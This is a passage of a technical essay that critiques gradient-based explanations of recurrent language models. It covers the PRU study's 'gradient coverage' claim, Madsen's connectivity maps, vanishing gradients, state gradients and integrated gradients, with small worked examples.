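The best PRU clearly beat the plain LSTMs with no more parameters. But with a single group, the PRU did slightly worse than an LSTM with the same number of units. So the pyramid didn't lower perplexity by itself in these models, and the gain came with the groups and the longer context vectors they allowed without adding parameters. In smaller one-layer models, the pyramid did lower perplexity, by 0.6 points on the Penn Treebank and about 1 point on WikiText-2. The pyramid's own effect matters for the gradient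 plots because the pyramid is the part of the design that changes how gradients reach the embeddings.

The PRU's lead over AWD-LSTM is less certain. Salesforce Research, which released the AWD-LSTM code, gives training settings that bring that model to about 56.5 and 64.7, almost the same as the PRU, though the PRU has fewer parameters. NLP-progress' *Language modeling*, a list of published results, includes two other models from 2018 that score about 54.5 on the Penn Treebank.

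### What the researchers plotted

For each of five test sentences, one display shows each model's heatmap of the context words next to the five words that the model ranked highest as the next word. A word's score is its squared gradient, and a larger red part in its cell means a higher score. Mehta and colleagues report that the PRU generally gave more relevance to contextual words than the LSTM did. Their examples are "southeast", "cost", "face" and "introduced", each from a different sentence, and they think these words helped the PRU make more confident predictions.

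The other display is the gradient matrix for a test sequence, with a row for each word and a column for each embedding dimension, much like the plots Li and colleagues made for sentiment. To compute the loss, the researchers treated the word the model ranked highest as the correct answer. They report that the PRU had "better gradient coverage" than the LSTM, meaning that more of its matrix was visibly different from zero. They took this to suggest that the PRU bases its decisions on more features, and that it updates more parameters at each step and therefore trains faster. They noted that AWD-LSTM needed 500 epochs, or passes through the training data, with the PRU and 750 with the LSTM.

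They gave no formula for coverage. The heatmap caption also uses "coverage", but for the red share of one word's cell, which represents that word's squared-gradient score. A model could have high scores for a few words and an almost empty gradient matrix, or the other way round.

### Whether "southeast" and "cost" should matter

The highlighted words look sensible, but it isn't clear that a good model needs them. One sentence ends "southeast of san francisco". If the models were predicting the last word, as seems likely, "san" almost determines it, and "southeast" adds little. Another sentence contains "typically cost about $ N", where N stands for any number. "Cost" suggests that a price is coming, but after the dollar sign a model can predict a number without using "cost". A reader who knows what the sentence is about will find both words relevant, which makes the heatmap plausible. It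 may also be faithful, but an LSTM that relied less on "southeast" wouldn't be making a mistake.

The score also has no sign, as Arras and colleagues had pointed out a year earlier, so "cost" could have been pushing the model toward its top prediction or toward another word. Deleting "cost" from the sentence and comparing how far each model's top probability fell would have been a simple check, even with the known faults of deletion. Without such a check, the claim that these words make the PRU more confident is a guess about cause based on a difference between two heatmaps.

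Five sentences are also a very small sample. The researchers measured confidence on 3,687 contexts from the validation text, and they could have computed gradients for those too. They don't explain how they picked the five sentences. They also don't name a word that the PRU weighted more heavily in the remaining sentence, "he visits the same department every two or three weeks".

### The gradient at the logits

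There is a more general difficulty with comparing gradient sizes between models, and it starts at the output layer. Write zᵢ for the logit of word *i*, pᵢ for its probability after softmax, and *c* for the word treated as correct. The loss is

L = −log p꜀ = −z꜀ + log(e^z₁ + e^z₂ + …)

Differentiate with respect to zᵢ. The first term gives −1 if *i* is the correct word and 0 otherwise. The second gives e^zᵢ divided by the sum of all the exponentials, which is just pᵢ. So

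∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − yᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 for the correct word and 0 for every other word. The gradient at the logits is the model's probability minus the target.

The four candidates to follow "So long and thanks for" had probabilities of .44, .33, .15 and .08. Treating "all" as correct gives a gradient of (−.56, .33, .15, .08). The entries always add up to zero, apart from rounding. Raising the logit of "all" lowers the loss, and raising any other candidate's logit increases it in proportion to that candidate's probability.

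The PRU study treats the model's most probable word as the correct one. If that word has probability 0.9, its logit gets a gradient of −0.1, and the gradients for the other words' logits add up to +0.1. If it has probability 0.3, these values are −0.7 and +0.7. Back-propagation starts from these values, so all the later gradients depend on how confident the model was.

The chain rule makes the dependence exact. Let *q* be the rivals' probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. Then the gradient with respect to any context word's embedding is

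(1 − p꜀) × (q-weighted average of the rivals' logit gradients − gradient of the favourite's logit)

The part in the second pair of brackets describes how the context word affects the favourite's logit relative to those of its rivals. The factor in front is the total probability the model gave to the rivals, and it is the same for every context word and embedding dimension. If two models had identical second factors, but one gave its favourite a probability of 0.3 and the other 0.9, the less confident model would have gradients 7 times as large and squared-gradient scores 49 times as large. As p꜀ approaches 1, every entry in the gradient matrix approaches zero if the logit gradients stay bounded, however many features the model used to reach its answer.

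A heatmap of loss gradients therefore partly reflects the model's uncertainty. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (2018) suggests visualising a network's gradients to see how much error arises at certain outputs and where it is distributed. When the model's top prediction is treated as the correct answer, the only "error" left is the model's uncertainty about that prediction. *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (2023) lists several earlier works that use gradients to quantify a trained network's uncertainty.

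### Which way confidence pushes the comparison

The PRU was more confident than the LSTM. Mehta and colleagues computed the entropy of each model's next-word probabilities, which is high when the probabilities are spread over many words. The mean was 3.80 for the PRU and 3.93 for the LSTM. If they used natural logarithms, these values correspond to choosing among about 45 and 51 equally likely words, respectively.

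So if the second factor had been the same for both models, the PRU would have had slightly smaller gradients and a paler matrix. The researchers reported the opposite, so the factor 1 − p꜀ can't explain their finding and may even have hidden part of the difference.

However, the second factor is unlikely to be the same for both. A network can become more confident by scaling up all its logits, which also makes their slopes steeper. Suppose there are only two candidate words and the likelier word's logit is higher by 1, which gives it a probability of .73 and makes the first factor .27. Doubling every logit raises the probability to .88 and cuts the first factor to .12, but it also doubles the slopes, so the gradient shrinks only to about 89% of its former size. If the logits differ by 0.5 instead, doubling them makes the gradient 42% larger, even though the network has become more confident.

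The net effect of greater confidence can thus be larger or smaller gradients, especially for models as uncertain as these. Entropy alone can't correct the raw gradient sizes.

The scale of the embeddings causes a similar problem. If all of an LSTM's input embeddings are multiplied by 10 and the first layer's input weights are divided by 10, every prediction stays the same, but the input gradients become a tenth as large and the squared-gradient scores a hundredth as large. Two models with identical predictions can therefore have very different heatmaps on a shared colour scale. Mehta and colleagues found that words of the same part of speech had more widely spread embeddings in the PRU than in the LSTM. If this means that the PRU's embeddings were larger overall, their scale would also have tended to shrink the PRU's gradients.

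Gradient × input avoids this problem because the factor of 10 in the embedding cancels the factor of a tenth in the gradient. Dividing each word's score by the sentence total also avoids it, and removes the factor 1 − p꜀. But then "more relevance to contextual words" can only mean that these words have a larger share of the total, and the paper doesn't explain whether it compares shares or raw scores.

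### How coverage depends on the threshold

Raw gradient size matters even more for coverage. In both models, every entry of a word's embedding feeds into all the gates, so entries of the gradient matrix are hardly ever exactly zero, and counting every non-zero entry would give both models coverage close to 100%. The coverage a reader sees in a heatmap is the share of entries large enough for their colour to be visible.

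Neither the text nor the caption gives a colour scale for the matrices or indicates whether the two models share one. Mehta's code for the unit, in *PRU.py*, contains only the forward computation, so it doesn't provide this information either.

The result can depend on this choice. In the invented example below, each cell lists the absolute gradients of one word for four embedding dimensions.

| Word | Model A | Model B |
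|---|---|---|
| cost | 0.80, 0.03, 0.30, 0.02 | 0.09, 0.07, 0.08, 0.06 |
| about | 0.04, 0.20, 0.02, 0.03 | 0.06, 0.07, 0.06, 0.08 |
| $ | 0.40, 0.02, 0.60, 0.04 | 0.07, 0.09, 0.06, 0.08 |

Model A has a few large gradients and model B has many small ones. Coverage is the share of the 12 entries above the threshold:

| Rule for counting an entry as filled | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.01 | 100% | 100% |
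| Above 0.05 | 42% | 100% |
| Above 0.1 | 42% | 0% |
| Above 0.1, after multiplying B by 7 | 42% | 100% |
| Above a tenth of the model's own largest entry | 42% | 100% |

Depending on the threshold, the two models have equal coverage, B has more, or A has more. The factor of 7 in the fourth row corresponds to a drop in the top prediction's probability from 0.9 to 0.3. With a fixed threshold of 0.1, such a drop in confidence could take model B from no coverage to full coverage without any change in the features it uses.

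Scaling each matrix by its own largest entry, as in the last row, removes the effect of overall size. If the researchers scaled their plots this way, and each matrix explains a single prediction, the factor 1 − p꜀ cancels, so confidence no longer works against their finding through that factor. But this scaling makes the result depend heavily on one extreme value. Doubling only model A's largest entry, from 0.80 to 1.60, would raise its threshold from 0.08 to 0.16. Doubling it again would raise the threshold to 0.32 and cut A's coverage from 42% to 25%.

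Rows near the top could also look fuller simply because they come first, if the plotted loss covered every position in the sequence, as the training loss does. An early word would then receive gradients from all the later predictions, but the last word from only one. The paper's reference to the top predicted word suggests that the plotted loss covers a single prediction, but doesn't confirm it.

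### Whether a filled column is a feature

Even if the two plots shared a sensible scale and the PRU's matrix were still fuller, this would not necessarily show that the PRU uses more of the information in each embedding, because the columns of the matrix are not features in the ordinary sense. A property such as "is a verb" or "refers to money" may correspond to a direction that runs across many of the 400 dimensions.

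You can also rotate the coordinate axes without changing an LSTM's predictions, by rotating all of its input embeddings and applying the opposite rotation in the first layer's input weights. If a word has a gradient of (5, 0), rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns it into about (3.54, 3.54). Its length is still 5, so the squared-gradient score doesn't change, but coverage doubles from one of the two columns to both. A measure of how many features a model uses shouldn't depend on a rotation that leaves the model's behaviour unchanged.

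Another reason the PRU's design makes a fuller matrix more likely is that its half-length copy of the embedding averages three neighbouring entries at a time. If a prediction depended on just one of these averages, with a slope of 3, each of the three entries would have a slope of 1. The matrix would then have three filled cells, although the network used a single number. An LSTM that relied on one embedding entry with a slope of 3 would have one filled cell. This is an extreme case, since an LSTM's input weights normally spread gradients over many entries as well. But the averaging would add the same amount to neighbouring columns even in a PRU with random weights.

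Mehta and colleagues present these multiple paths to the embedding layer as a strength of the design and compare them to training a network on several tasks at once. They may well be right. But if the paths themselves fill in the matrix, a fuller matrix is evidence about the architecture, and we can't also count it as evidence that the trained model found more features worth using.

An empty cell is ambiguous too. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) found widespread saturation in an image classifier and hypothesised that the gradients for important features shrink only after the network has learned those features adequately. If language models behave similarly, some empty cells in the LSTM's paler matrix could represent features that the model uses heavily and has already learned well.

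### From input gradients to faster training

Inferring training speed from coverage confuses the input gradient with the gradient that training uses. The PRU study's matrix has embedding dimensions along one side and the words of a test sequence along the other, so it contains no gradients for the recurrent weights. *RNNbow* (2019), a tool for visualising how recurrent networks learn, plots the gradient with respect to the weights instead.

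A word's input gradient can be zero even when the gradients for the weights it feeds into are not. Suppose a word's embedding is a single number, 2, which feeds two units through weights of 1 and −1, and the loss rises by 1 whenever either unit's value rises by 1. The input gradient is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, so the word's cell in the gradient matrix is blank. The gradient for each weight is 1 × 2 = 2, so a training step would change both weights.

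The only real link between input gradients and training updates is the embedding table, where a word's input gradients add up to the training gradient for its row. But AWD-LSTM also uses this table for its output layer. Since softmax gives every word in the vocabulary some probability, the output layer updates nearly every row at each step, even for words that don't occur in the text. A training step on the Penn Treebank also combines 40 sequences, usually of about 70 words each, so gaps in the matrix for one sequence are weak evidence of gaps in the whole update.

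The training loss compares the prediction with the word that came next, while the plotted loss compares it with the word the model gives the highest probability. If the next word after "So long and thanks for" were "that", the gradient at the logits would be (.44, .33, .15, −.92), and training would lower the logit for "all" instead of raising it. The plot also comes from a trained model run on test text, and gradients can look quite different early in training, when most of the learning happens.

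Larger gradients don't necessarily mean larger updates either. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* describes clipping, which scales the whole gradient down to a norm of 0.25 whenever its norm is larger than that. Gradients with norms of 1 and 10 therefore both have a norm of 0.25 when the optimiser applies the learning rate. Mehta and colleagues followed the same training strategy.

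### The 500 and 750 epochs

The two epoch counts look more like settings than measurements, although it would be useful if the PRU did converge in two thirds of the epochs, whatever the explanation. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* reports training for 750 epochs and then fine-tuning, but doesn't claim that the network needed 750 epochs to converge. In the commands that Salesforce Research released, an LSTM trains for 500 epochs on the Penn Treebank and 750 on WikiText-2. The 500-epoch run reaches a test perplexity of about 58.8 before fine-tuning, the same figure that Mehta and colleagues quote for AWD-LSTM.

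An LSTM can thus also converge in 500 epochs under different settings. The released command uses batches of 20 sequences, while the original experiments used 40. This gives roughly twice as many updates per epoch, so the two runs shouldn't be compared by epochs. Mehta and colleagues don't specify which dataset their figures of 500 and 750 epochs refer to, or how they decided that a model had converged.

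Even if the difference in epochs is real, connecting it with coverage would require a different kind of evidence, because many things about an architecture can affect the number of epochs. *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales* (2018) reports that the quasi-recurrent neural network, another alternative to the LSTM, also needed fewer epochs on both datasets.

Fewer epochs may not save time, either. Mehta warns in a code comment that the PRU runs slower than an LSTM because it can't use cuDNN, Nvidia's optimised library for neural networks. The PRU trains for 500 epochs and the LSTM for 750, so the PRU finishes first only if each of its epochs takes less than one and a half times as long as an LSTM epoch. The slowdown comes from the software rather than the architecture, but someone training the model in 2018 would have noticed it.

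### What a sound comparison would need

A better version of the study would begin by fixing a formula for coverage before looking at any plots. One simple candidate, which uses only quantities from the gradient matrix, is

(sum of absolute values)² / (number of entries × sum of squares)

This measure equals 1 when all the entries have the same size, and 1/n when only one of the *n* entries is nonzero. Multiplying the matrix by a constant doesn't change it, and it needs no threshold. In the invented matrices, it is 0.40 for model A and 0.98 for model B. It still depends on the choice of axes, so it measures how evenly the gradient is spread over the columns, not how many features the model uses.

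The gradients should then be computed for the same word in the same context in both models. If each model's most probable word is used instead, the plots may explain different predictions, for example "weeks" for one model and "days" for the other. The difference between the logits of two fixed candidates would be a better quantity to differentiate than the loss, because this removes the factor 1 − p꜀. The gradients would still depend on the scale of the logits, which could perhaps be addressed by comparing only contexts where the two models give the candidates similar probabilities.

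The most informative control would be to compare an untrained PRU with an untrained LSTM. If the PRU already has higher coverage with random weights, the difference comes from the architecture. It would also help to vary the pyramid and the groups separately. The single-group PRU has the pyramid but a worse perplexity than the LSTM, so if it also had high coverage, coverage would be unlikely to explain why the four-group version predicts well. Several training runs of each model would also be necessary, because two runs of the same architecture may differ in coverage as much as an LSTM and a PRU do.

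To support the claim about features, the researchers would have to change the input and observe the output. For example, they could remove one direction of the embedding space at a time, in many contexts, and count how many removals noticeably affect the prediction. To support the claim about training, they would need the parameter gradients computed during training, with the same batch size and stopping rule for both models.

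The PRU may still use more features, since something must explain its lower perplexity at a similar number of parameters. But the perplexities are much better evidence for the architecture than the gradient plots, which add little further support.

Gradient coverage in this sense doesn't appear to have caught on as a measure. *DeFINE* (2019), a later method for building token embeddings, adds a direct link between its input and output layers and describes the benefit as better gradient flow, meaning that training signals pass through the network more easily. Researchers have better-defined tools for summarising a whole matrix of gradients. *State Gradients for RNN Memory Analysis* (2018) takes the derivatives of an LSTM's hidden state, rather than its loss, with respect to an input embedding. It computes the singular values of the resulting matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches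 vectors in each of a set of perpendicular directions. These values require no visibility threshold and don't change when the embedding axes are rotated. Large values mark the directions in embedding space that the network carries over best into its memory, so researchers can use them to track how long it retains different kinds of words.

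## Using gradients to see how far back a recurrent model looks

A recurrent network can complete many words correctly from their first few letters, so two networks with the same accuracy may differ a lot in how much earlier text they use. *Visualizing memorization in RNNs* (Madsen, 2019) uses gradients to show this difference. Its maps give each earlier character a single shade of green, and the reader looks at how far back the green extends. Gradient coverage instead concerns how many embedding dimensions a model responds to.

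### Connectivity on an autocomplete task

Madsen trained three networks to complete words in text8, a standard collection of Wikipedia text. Each network reads one character at a time, in sequences of up to 200 characters. After each character, it predicts which of the 16,384 most common words the character belongs to. The space before a word counts as part of it, so at the space the network must predict the word from the preceding text alone.

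The three networks were an LSTM, a gated recurrent unit (GRU) network and a Nested LSTM. GRUs have gates like an LSTM's but no separate memory cell. The Nested LSTM updates its memory cell with a second, inner LSTM and was supposed to retain information for longer. After two passes through the training data, the GRU network predicted the right word 52.01% of the time on test text, the LSTM 51.40% and the Nested LSTM 47.10%.

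To see which earlier characters mattered, Madsen took the logit of the correct word and computed its gradient with respect to each character read so far:

connectivity of character *k* = ‖∂(logit of the correct word) / ∂(input at *k*)‖

This is a gradient norm. Madsen discusses three words from one passage.

The first example is the prediction of "learning" after two characters of input. The Nested LSTM had almost no connectivity to earlier words and suggested only common words beginning with "l". The LSTM and the GRU network both suggested "learning", but the GRU network gave it a higher probability and had a stronger link to the earlier word "advanced".

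The word "grammar" occurs twice. The first time, little text precedes it, and no network suggested it until at least four of its letters had appeared. The second time, the GRU network suggested it after only one letter. The other two networks still needed at least four, although they had the same preceding text as input.

When the LSTM had been given only the first letter of the last word, "schools", it had strong connectivity to almost the whole sentence, but its suggestions were far from correct and had little to do with the words it was connected to. Madsen concluded that this LSTM was capable of long-term memorisation but not of long-term contextual understanding.

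### Memory without understanding

The gradient supports part of this reading. If the derivative of a logit with respect to an early character is nonzero, changing that character's input changes the logit, so some trace of the character must have survived to the end. But the trace may be very slight. If the display shades each character relative to the strongest link in the sentence, a network with weak links everywhere would look the same as one with strong links everywhere. A large gradient also doesn't show that anyone could recover the early word from the network's state, which is what "memorisation" suggests.

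The other half of the reading, that the model lacks understanding, is based entirely on the bad suggestions. The map explains the logit of "schools", the correct word, but the LSTM suggested other words, so it is not very surprising that the suggestions seem unrelated to the highlighted text. The highlighted words might have been lowering the logit of "schools", which a norm can't show, or raising the logits of thousands of words by the same amount, which would leave the suggestions unchanged. To find out what led to the bad suggestions, Madsen would have had to differentiate the logits of the suggested words, preferably minus the logit of "schools".

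Replacing the early words in the sentence with unrelated ones and checking whether the LSTM's suggestions change could separate the possibilities. If the suggestions stay the same, the network was sensitive to the early text only in the sense that tiny changes moved one logit. If they change to other words that don't fit, the network was using the early text badly, and "memory without understanding" would be a fair description.

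The "grammar" example is better evidence, though it covers only one word, because it doesn't depend on the gradient. The word appears both with and without useful context, and the context improves the GRU network's suggestions but not the LSTM's.

### Accuracy by number of letters seen

Madsen also measured accuracy on the test data, without using gradients, for each number of letters the network had already seen, starting from zero, when it had seen only the space. The GRU network was more accurate when it had seen few letters, and the LSTM network was more accurate when it had seen more. These advantages nearly cancel, which explains how the networks' maps could differ so much while their overall accuracy differed by only 0.61 percentage points.

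This is the strongest evidence in the article for a difference between the two networks, but it doesn't show how much earlier text either one uses. Before seeing any letters of a word, a network has to rely on earlier text, but the previous two or three words may be enough. Measuring the distance requires removing the distant text and seeing how much worse the predictions get. *State Gradients for Analyzing Memory in LSTM Language Models*, by Verwimp, Van hamme and Wambacq, describes such a study by Khandelwal and colleagues, who dropped, shuffled and replaced earlier words. On average, the language model they tested used about 200 words of context. It could copy words from roughly the nearest 50, but kept only a rough sense of what the more distant ones meant.

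Madsen cautions that the maps allow comparisons only on the same dataset and on a specific example, and that the GRU's advantage very likely depends on the task and on training settings such as the number of units. Later results suggest this caution was right. Verwimp and colleagues trained both kinds of network to predict words in the Penn Treebank. The influence of earlier words faded only slightly more slowly in the GRU than in the LSTM, and the GRU had worse perplexity (108.2 against 103.8).

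### Why distant gradients shrink

A recurrent network passes information forward through its hidden state, the vector it updates after each input. Call this state hₜ after input *t*. An input at position *k* affects a score S at position *T* only by changing hₖ, which changes hₖ₊₁, and so on. By the chain rule, the input gradient is a product with one factor for every step in between:

∂S/∂xₖ = ∂S/∂h_T × ∂h_T/∂h_T₋₁ × … × ∂hₖ₊₁/∂hₖ × ∂hₖ/∂xₖ

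Only the number of factors in the middle depends on the distance. Each factor is a matrix, but the effect is easier to see with single numbers. If every factor is 0.9, the product after 50 steps is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012) prove the general version in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*. If no step can multiply a vector's length by more than some number η below 1, the gradient shrinks at least as fast as η raised to the number of steps. The product can also grow, and if every factor is 1.1, it reaches about 117 after 50 steps.

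In an ungated network, each factor combines the recurrent weights with the slope of the activation function. That slope is at most 1 for tanh and at most 1/4 for the sigmoid, so the gradient often shrinks. An LSTM gives the gradient a better route through its memory cell. The new cell value is the old value times the forget gate, plus new content, so the factor per step along that route is just the forget gate. Over 50 steps, a gate held at 0.99 leaves about 0.61 of the gradient, while a gate held at 0.9 leaves about 0.005.

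Squaring makes the decline much steeper. The 0.005 becomes about 0.00003, and in general a squared-gradient score fades as much in 25 steps as a gradient norm does in 50. If a network multiplies the gradient by 0.9 at every step, the context is long, and the words are otherwise equal, the last ten words get about 65% of the total gradient norm and 88% of the total squared gradient. Someone looking at the squared map would conclude that the network had a much shorter memory, even though both maps come from the same derivatives. Madsen's choice of the norm was therefore sensible for this purpose.

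In real networks, the decay factor varies from word to word. Verwimp and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to the influence of individual words on an LSTM's memory cell. With each later word, the fitted influence of "the" was multiplied by about 0.52, and that of "congressional" by about 0.90. At those rates, "the" keeps about 0.1% of its original influence after ten words, and "congressional" keeps about a third. Some of a heatmap's emphasis on recent words therefore reflects what the network has learned to discard.

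State space models, a newer family, also update a state step by step, and *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (2025) proves under fairly general conditions that a token's influence in them decays exponentially with distance. *Sessa* (2026) analyses a design with feedback in which the decay can be polynomial, which is far slower over long texts. An influence equal to 1 divided by the distance is still 0.002 after 500 steps, whereas one multiplied by 0.9 at each step falls to about 10⁻²³.

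### When a small gradient means the word was ignored

If a forget gate close to zero has erased the memory cell, and no other route carries information about the word forward, the word's gradient is close to zero and replacing it with any other word would not change the prediction.

A word can have almost no gradient because the network has stored it reliably. El Hihi and Bengio, in *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-Term Dependencies*, explain that to store information reliably, a network has to keep its state near a stable point, so that noise in later inputs can't push it away. Near such a point, each step shrinks small differences, so the gradient, which multiplies the factors from every step, quickly goes to zero.

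A single unit might replace its value *x* with tanh(2*x*) at every step, where "not" early in a sentence sets the starting value to 0.5 and any other word sets it to −0.5. Ten steps later, the value is about 0.96 if the word was "not" and −0.96 otherwise, so the network has kept the information perfectly and even amplified it. Yet the slope of the final value with respect to the starting value is about 0.0000002, because starting from 0.49 or 0.51 would give almost the same result. A gradient heatmap would leave "not" blank, and multiplying such a small gradient by the input would hardly help. Replacing "not" with another word would reveal the dependence, because the final value would change from 0.96 to −0.96.

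Pascanu and colleagues make the same distinction in more general terms. When the product goes to zero, the later state doesn't depend on small changes to the earlier one, because the network would reach the same stable point from anywhere nearby. Swapping one word for another may move the earlier state much further.

In *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) describe an experiment in which both situations seem to occur. They gave an LSTM 100-step sequences that were random noise except for one block of steps that identified which of two classes the sequence belonged to. They then compared the gradient map with the block's known position, using a measure that is 0 when the two don't overlap.

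| Position of the informative block | LSTM accuracy | Overlap of map and block |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 0–30 | 53.4% | 0.000 |
| Steps 30–70 | 98.6% | 0.000 |
| Steps 70–100 | 100.0% | 0.019 |

With the block at the start, the LSTM did little better than guessing, so it was barely using those steps, and the blank map was right. With the block in the middle, the LSTM was almost always correct. It must have used steps 30 to 70, since everything else was noise, but the map was just as blank there. The gradients alone can't distinguish these two cases. The overlap measure also depends on gradient size, which could lower all three values. But the maps themselves showed importance only in the last few steps, even for a sequence with its block in the middle.

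The same researchers found that recent inputs can get high scores even when they are uninformative. They trained an LSTM to recognise which task a person was performing from a series of brain scans, with a rest period at the end of each series. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, yet more than 70% of the top-scoring tenth of the LSTM's inputs came from that period. Deleting that tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2%. Ismail and colleagues had also built a modified LSTM that could attend directly to all earlier inputs, which gives gradients a short path back. Deleting the inputs ranked highest by the modified network's saliency map lowered the ordinary LSTM's accuracy by 6%. The ordinary LSTM evidently depended on inputs that its own gradients had ranked too low.

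Changing the training can also reduce the bias. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) reports that saliency maps from an LSTM trained with its method highlighted informative inputs equally well at early, middle and late positions. But the method produces a different network, so it is of limited use for explaining an existing one.

It isn't clear how often ordinary language models store words in the secure way that makes gradients vanish. Johnston, Patel and colleagues (2024) trained more than 40,000 recurrent networks for *Revisiting the problem of learning long-term dependencies in recurrent neural networks*. Their results contradict the common belief that networks whose gradients vanish or explode during training learn long-term dependencies poorly. They also found that networks can learn to retain information without settling near stable points of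 the kind El Hihi and Bengio described. So a blank distant word in a heatmap may mean several things. A user can check whether the word matters by replacing it with a few alternatives and seeing if the prediction changes.

### Training signals and state gradients

Two other tools from the same period use closely related derivatives to study memory in recurrent networks: *RNNbow*, by Dylan Cashman and colleagues, and the state gradient method of Lyan Verwimp and colleagues. They take derivatives of different quantities than connectivity does, so they can be used to answer different questions.

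| Tool | Derivative of | With respect to | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | The correct word's logit | Each earlier character | Which earlier characters would most change this word's score if nudged? |
| RNNbow | The training loss at one position | The recurrent weights, as used at each earlier step | How far back does an error reach when it changes the weights? |
| State gradients | The network's internal state | The embedding of a word some steps back | Which properties of that word still affect the state? |

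*RNNbow* uses the example "The man bought a toy for his dog". For the network to learn that "his" goes with "man", an error at "his" must affect how the network updates its state at "man", five words earlier. Ordinary back-propagation adds up the contributions of all errors at all steps, but the tool stores them separately and draws a stacked bar for each step, with one segment for every later error that contributed to it.

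Cashman and colleagues tried it on a small ungated network with 100 hidden units, trained to predict the next character in the source code of the Linux kernel. The training signal travelled back only 2 to 5 characters before it became negligible. Early in training, most of each bar came from errors at most two steps away. Later the bars became more mixed, which the researchers interpret as the network learning longer dependencies.

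The signal contains the same product of per-step factors as connectivity, so it vanishes for the same reason. But it also depends on the gradient of the loss, which is close to zero when the network is confident and correct. A short bar late in training can therefore mean that the network has nothing left to learn there.

A short horizon doesn't strictly limit memory either. The network uses the same recurrent weights at every step, so an update prompted by a three-character dependency also changes how it carries information over thirty characters. This may partly explain why Johnston and colleagues found vanishing gradients to be a poor guide to what networks learn, though their experiments would have to be extended to show it.

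*State Gradients for RNN Memory Analysis* computes the derivatives of the network's state, rather than its prediction, with respect to the embeddings of words a fixed number of steps back, and averages the resulting matrix over a whole text. The matrix's singular values show how strongly the memory cell still responds to different directions in the embedding space. On the Penn Treebank, these values fell sharply over about five words, but some influence remained after more than 20. The largest singular value also made up a growing share of the total, so the memory was more selective for words further back.

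The method can also track a chosen property, such as grammatical number. Subtracting the average embedding of singular nouns from that of plural nouns gives a direction for number, and the matrix shows how much of a change in that direction reaches the cell. After a delay of one word or more, the LSTM retained the distinction between common and proper nouns better than the distinction between singular and plural.

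The tool measures the state, so it is closer than connectivity to what Madsen meant by memorisation. But the output layer may ignore something the state retains, so state gradients can't show that a word influenced the prediction. Averaging can also hide memory. If a word raises a unit's activation in half of its contexts and lowers it equally in the other half, its average gradient is zero.

Verwimp and colleagues tested the method on a task where they knew what the network had to remember. In a sequence such as A, fifteen Bs, C, fifteen As, the first A determines which letter the network must write after the C. An LSTM learned the task almost perfectly. The influence of the first A on the memory cell fell at first, then rose as the time to write the As approached, and was slight after 32 steps, when the network no longer needed it. A separate classifier could identify the letter from the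 cell until about the same point, after which its accuracy dropped to just above chance. In this network, at least, the gradients didn't vanish while the cell still held the information.

The same paper revises some of the earlier results, because the original singular values depended on how widely the embeddings were spread. One LSTM had learned its embeddings along with its other weights, and another used embeddings trained beforehand on a much larger collection of news text. Before correction, the largest singular value for the current word was 2.66 in the first network and 0.55 in the second, which suggests that the second responded much less to its input. After the researchers rescaled the embedding space so that every direction had the same variance, the order reversed, and words also influenced the second network for longer. Pronouns, which had the strongest effect of any word class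 in the 2018 study, now ranked behind nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. The new networks also trained on longer sequences, so rescaling may not explain all of the change in word-class ranking.

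## Small worked examples in which the gradient misleads

A recurrent network can store a word so securely that the gradient with respect to it is almost zero. The same failure can occur in a function of a single number. One-line examples can also show how noise, shared shifts of the logits and the gap between one word and the next make the gradient misleading. These examples are small enough that readers can check by hand what each published remedy fixes and what drawbacks it has.

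### Saturation and integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the function

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

which equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 from there on. Moving x from 0 to 2 raises f from 0 to 1. But f is flat at x = 2, so the gradient there is 0, and so are the squared-gradient score and gradient × input. These zeros are correct for a small nudge, since changing 2 to 2.01 does nothing. They are wrong as an answer to the question of why f is 1 and not 0.

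The remedy is to collect slopes along the way. Choose a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information, and move from it to the real input in a straight line, x′ + α(x − x′), with α running from 0 to 1. The total change in f is the integral of its rate of change along this line, and the chain rule splits that rate into one term for each input number:

f(x) − f(x′) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ dα

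where each derivative is evaluated at the point x′ + α(x − x′). The integrated gradients score of input number *i* is the *i*th term of the sum, which is the distance it travelled times its average slope on the way. The scores therefore add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. Multiplying the average slope, 0.5, by the distance, 2, gives a score of 1, which equals the change in output. For a sentence, the method moves all the embeddings at once and then sums the scores of each word's dimensions, as *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) describes.

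The integral takes more computation than a single gradient, because a program approximates it by averaging the gradient over *m* evenly spaced points, each of which needs its own forward and backward pass. If we count the slope at the corner x = 1 as 0, 20 points give a score of 0.9 in the example and 300 points give 0.993. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the right value, but they used 100 to 1,000 for an LSTM translation system because it was highly nonlinear. By completeness, the scores should add up to f(x) − f(x′), and if they don't, the user needs more points.

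Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the change in output from the baseline, but it doesn't determine how to divide that total among the inputs. For example, the function min(x₁, x₂) returns the smaller of two numbers, so its output rises from 0 at a baseline of (0, 0) to 1 at an input of (1, 3). Along the straight line between those points, x₁ is always the smaller number, so integrated gradients gives it the whole score of 1 and gives x₂ nothing. Another method changes the inputs one at a time and averages over both orders, which gives each input 0.5. Setting either input to 0 makes the result 0, so both are necessary. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective. The same problem arises with words that matter only in combination.

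Another reason they preferred gradients to LRP is that two networks can give the same output for every input and still receive different LRP scores. LRP depends on how the network is built, while gradients and integrated gradients depend only on the function it computes.

### The choice of baseline for text

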